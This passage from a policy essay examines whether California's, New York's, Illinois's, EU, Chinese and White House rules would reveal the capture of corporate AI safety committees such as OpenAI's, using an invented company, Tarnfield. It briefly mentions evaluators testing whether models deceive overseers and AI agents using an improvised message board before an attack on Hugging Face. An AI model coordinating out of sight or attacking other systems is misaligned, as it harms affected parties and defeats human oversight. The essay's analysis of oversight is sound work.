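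The dismissals are weak evidence that a faction has captured any of the three bodies, because nothing public shows that the researchers belonged to any of them. The dismissals may still have affected the information that reaches overseers. The Wall Street Journal reported friction inside OpenAI over the scope of METR's investigation. Korbak said he had worried that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of safety staff, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. If employees who argue for access lose their jobs, evaluators may learn less even if the committees' members stay the same.

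### Talking to outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need employees' help because evaluators can't ask for a test log they don't know exists. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Wang feared that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

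The researchers are parties to the dispute, and employees who keep quiet are hard to count. But even moderate fear could keep many objections from becoming public. Suppose fear makes a documented objection in the invented example five times less likely to become public, so the chance falls from 30 to 6 per cent at captured bodies and from 5 to 1 per cent at healthy ones. A public objection would still mean a 60 per cent chance of capture, but on average only two of the 100 bodies would produce one, instead of ten.

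Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, tests whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them. OpenAI drew up a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, NPR reported. Von Arx said none of the assessors could read Slack, OpenAI's staff messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

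Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits essential. Outsiders would at least learn from a published refusal which subject OpenAI did not want to discuss on the record.

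Such rules give some protection to employees on the list, who can answer questions knowing that the company has approved the contact. A worried employee who is not on the list might have the most important information, but the rules help that person much less because management would learn of the approach before the conversation began.

When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR "employee-like access", it told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories. One of these is model architectures, the internal designs of its models, which it considers especially likely to leak. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, have to find out whether they may talk to METR at all. Anthropic's rule might not have prevented the dispute at OpenAI, which began with a suspected leak about a model's design, but it would have made clear that frequent contact with METR was not in itself misconduct.

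OpenAI's fear of losing secrets is reasonable. The Free Press Journal reports that, weeks before the dismissals, the authorities arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company. But OpenAI could maintain strict secrecy and still tell its staff in writing which messaging apps they may use with evaluators, which subjects are off limits and whom to ask in doubtful cases. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but they are a poor guide to everyday conversations. If doubtful cases went to the SSC, employees could seek permission to talk without asking the managers whose decisions the evaluators are examining.

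## Do disclosure laws and outside audits reveal capture?

Companies choose most of what outsiders can see of their safety bodies, but several governments now require some disclosure. A rule is more likely to expose capture if it requires a company to say which body oversees safety and to report any change in that body, and if outsiders can check what the company says.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the company name the body? | Must it report a change? | Who can check? |
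|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Only if its published framework changes materially | The attorney general, mostly after a tip |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | Much as in California | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits start in 2028 | No | As in California | An independent auditor, every year |
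| EU Code of Practice | In use since August 2025 | It must tell the regulator who is responsible for what | Yes, if the division of responsibility changes | The EU's AI Office |
| China's ethics review measures | In force since December 2023 | Yes, in a state registry | Yes, including changes of members | State authorities |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | It must designate a board committee but need not publish the choice | No | An auditor that the company picks |

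### California: governance without a named body

SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework. The ninth, "instituting internal governance practices", comes closest to mentioning a safety body. A company could comply by describing a committee's powers in detail, or by writing that senior managers review every launch.

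The law requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. OpenAI would probably have to do this if it removed the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) from its framework. But it could replace every member of the SAG without changing the framework's text. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, since a company that writes little about its committee has few changes to report.

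SB 53 is more useful against bypass than against capture. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A company that skips a committee review promised in its framework must either leave the review out of the summary or lie about it. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

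Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and somebody has to notice the violation first. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing against making SB 53 the national standard, so it had a reason to stress the gaps, but the law's text supports it on this point because it requires neither an inspection nor an audit.

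### What a whistleblower can report

Whistleblowers therefore matter a great deal under SB 53. The law protects "covered employees", meaning those whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Members of a management review group like the SAG would probably qualify, but outside advisers and directors who are not employees would not.

The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Capture alone meets neither condition, so an employee who sees product managers take over a committee has a protected complaint only if the takeover breaks the company's framework or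 creates such a danger.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. That high standard should make some employees less afraid to report. But the reports are exempt from public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general will summarize them each year for the legislature and the governor, but the information will be anonymous and combined, so it is unlikely to show which company's committee had a problem.

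Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. Directors therefore get information that does not depend on a manager's summary. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. At OpenAI, the reports should also reach Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because he has a right to the directors' safety information.

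Quarterly reports can reach directors too late, however. At OpenAI, about two months passed between the first messages on the agents' improvised message board and the attack on Hugging Face. If an employee had used the internal channel in May, the directors might not have read the report until after the attack.

### New York: a registry that could ask for more

New York's RAISE Act will require a framework much like California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the governor approved the act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and both laws require details about internal governance. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also adds a disclosure statement and lets the state make further rules.

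DIGIT, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, will run the disclosure system. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, large developers need a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes.

New York will have more people to check what companies file. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT will also publish an annual report, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

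As of December 2026, the registration portal is open but the duties have not begun, so nobody knows yet how thorough these officials will be. Reviewers can find a vague or weak passage about governance by reading a framework, but they would also need to ask for internal records to find a committee that has stopped following a well-written one.

### Illinois: an auditor inside the company

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework and the annual audit begin on 1 January 2028. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, which has led some summaries to imply that audits start then too.

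The framework requirements copy California's almost word for word, including the phrase about internal governance practices. The filing that starts in 2027 lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but no safety body.

The audit could reveal much more. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with experience in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The report must then cover:

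- whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, which include following its own framework
- any material deviation, the reason for it and possible improvements
- the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel"
- the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest

Of the provisions in the three American laws, the one on internal controls comes closest to a test for capture. To judge whether senior staff are empowered, an auditor would probably need to ask what information they receive and what happens when they object. But the law mentions senior personnel, not committees, and doesn't say how to measure empowerment. One auditor might therefore read a year of minutes and interview former committee members, while another might only check that the job descriptions exist.

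The company must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The copy it sends to state officials can have the same redactions. A company may have good reason to redact how a model failed a cyber test, but would find it much harder to justify redacting the fact that a committee never saw the results.

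The auditor will also have a commercial reason to be lenient, since the developer chooses it and can choose another the next year. Licensing would reduce this pressure if a careless auditor could lose its licence. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

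### Europe: responsibilities for the regulator to see

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the act's duties are binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

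The safety chapter is more specific about governance than the American laws. Under its eighth commitment, signatories must define who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who gives independent assurance about it. They must also give these people suitable resources, including staff, computing power and access to information. A company that assigned oversight to a committee but withheld information the committee needed would break the code, even if the committee kept all its formal powers.

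A signatory describes this division of responsibility in its own framework, gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, and records later changes and the reasons for them. A company that moved oversight from one committee to another would have to say so. Replacing individual members would probably not count as a change, because the code deals with roles more than people.

The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, but signatories publish only a summary for the public, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The code also lets companies choose the overseer. OpenAI chose the directors of its Irish subsidiary, so what the AI Office learns about them may reveal little about the SSC in California.

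### China: the committee itself is mandatory

China goes further by requiring some organisations to set up an ethics committee. The requirement, in the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, has been in force since December 2023 and covers universities, companies and other organisations whose work in AI, medicine or the life sciences touches on sensitive ethical questions. The committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in ethics and law and people from outside the organisation. It can refuse to approve a project. Some AI work, such as developing algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, needs a second review by outside experts.

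The organisation must enter the committee's members, charter and working rules in a national registry within 30 days, update the entry when they change, and submit an annual report on the committee's work. None of the American laws requires this much. Under the measures, the authorities would learn of a change of members that a Californian regulator might never hear about.

But a registry entry doesn't show that a committee has influence. The organisation still appoints the members and pays most of them, and its own staff prepare much of the evidence. A company that needs a committee to operate also has a strong reason to create one that causes no trouble, and Meyer and Rowan would expect decoupling in that situation.

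There is little independent evidence of how these committees work inside Chinese AI companies. SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software, and Alibaba created ethics committees before the national rule took effect, but most of what is known about them comes from the companies. A count of the projects the committees rejected or altered would be more useful than the companies' accounts, especially if it included projects that managers badly wanted. The rule covers ethics broadly, so a committee could be diligent about privacy and never ask whether a model might escape human control.

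### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord created no new legal duties, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing".

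Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the outsider, and makes sure the company acts on them.

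The fourth layer addresses a weakness of OpenAI's SSC, which depends on managers for information. If an outside auditor reports to the committee, managers can no longer decide everything its members see. The committee might still learn only what the auditor was hired to look for, but it could compare the auditor's findings with management's briefing.

The accord is a single page, which leaves little room to define "independent", and nothing in its published summaries would exclude the co-opted directors whom Coles and colleagues found to be weak monitors. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies say they will meet regularly to agree on standards.

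Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if companies had to use accredited auditors. Her question is still a good one, because under the accord a company could hire a firm that knows little about AI models and truthfully announce that it had passed an independent audit.

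By December 2026 the signatories had carried out the accord unevenly, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety when they signed, so the fourth layer may have changed little for them. No public list shows which committee and auditor each signatory has designated. The government has set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, and its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in early February 2027. The report could recommend stronger rules, but the accord does not require it to cover whether the six companies have kept their promises.

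### Embedded evaluators and a joint standards body

An embedded evaluator works with a company for longer than a visiting annual auditor does and has some of the access an employee has. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began working with the outside evaluator METR in October, and OpenAI began working with four outside groups in November. This is faster than any of the laws, and an evaluator who is present from week to week may hear about a problem long before an auditor would. But OpenAI's announced plan does not cover how its committees work, and no evaluator has yet published findings about either company's safety bodies.

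The evaluators could still help detect capture indirectly. If METR finds a serious fault in a model and the SSC's members later say they never heard of it, somebody kept it from them. This would work best if the evaluators could send their findings straight to the committee. But the companies can end these arrangements, because no law requires them.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body to set safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the body will have no government oversight and that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch has become public.

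Such a body could be useful because its founders know better than most regulators which records a safety committee needs. It could require each member to give its committee raw test results, not only a summary. But the three companies would be writing rules for their own conduct. If they also chose the body's leaders and funded it, they would have the same means of control over it that managers have over an internal committee.

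### A committee that looks the same from outside

Suppose the invented company Tarnfield is large enough for all these rules to apply. Four employees sit on its Model Risk Committee. In its published framework, the company names the committee and promises that the committee will review the test results of every major model before release. In March 2028 management replaces two of the four with product managers and stops sending the committee test results. The committee keeps its name, its charter and its monthly meetings.

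The two new members would be almost invisible in the United States. Tarnfield's framework doesn't list the members, so it stays accurate and needs no update in California, New York or Illinois. The EU's AI Office would probably hear nothing either, because the committee still has the same role. China's registry would show the authorities both new names, but an official would also have to know that the newcomers work for the head of product. (With only four members, the committee would be too small for the Chinese rules in the first place.)

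The missing test results are a clearer violation. Tarnfield promised that the committee would review the results, but the committee doesn't receive them. Tarnfield is therefore breaking its own framework, which the American laws prohibit. When it releases its next model and writes that the Model Risk Committee "reviewed" it, that statement may also be unlawfully misleading, even though the committee did meet.

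In California, this would come to light only if an insider reported it. The four people who know the committee best (the two former members and the two original members who remain) could do so with legal protection if assessing severe risks is part of their job. But removal from the committee may end that part of the job, so the former members might not be sure that the law still covers them.

In Illinois, the auditor could discover the change without a whistleblower, just by asking for the committee's papers from before and after March 2028. If the auditor starts work in January 2029 and reports in April, and Tarnfield publishes the report in May, the public would learn of the change about 14 months after it happened. Tarnfield might have released several models by then.

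Tarnfield's directors could learn of the problem sooner under the White House accord, because the outside auditor reports to the board committee, but nobody would have to tell the public. An embedded evaluator might notice within weeks that the committee had stopped receiving the results, if the evaluator checked where they went. Even the agreements that protect OpenAI's SSC would not clearly cover the problem, since they require notice of a change in the committee's authority, and Tarnfield's committee has kept its authority but stopped receiving information.

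If Tarnfield had written a vaguer framework, promising only "appropriate internal review", most of these routes would be unavailable because no one could easily show that it had broken its promise. The Illinois auditor would still have to assess its internal controls, and the AI Office could still ask whether the committee had access to information, so these two rules depend least on what a company promises.

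New York could make the change visible more easily. Its law lets DIGIT decide what the disclosure statement must contain, so DIGIT might be able to ask who sits on the company's main safety body, whom they report to, and whether they receive all test results for major models. Tarnfield would then have to file a new statement if any answer materially changed, and a false answer would be easier to prove than a broken promise of "appropriate" review. If companies objected that publishing the names would expose staff to harassment or help competitors recruit them, DIGIT could keep the names confidential and publish only how many members had changed and how many reported to someone responsible for launching the product.
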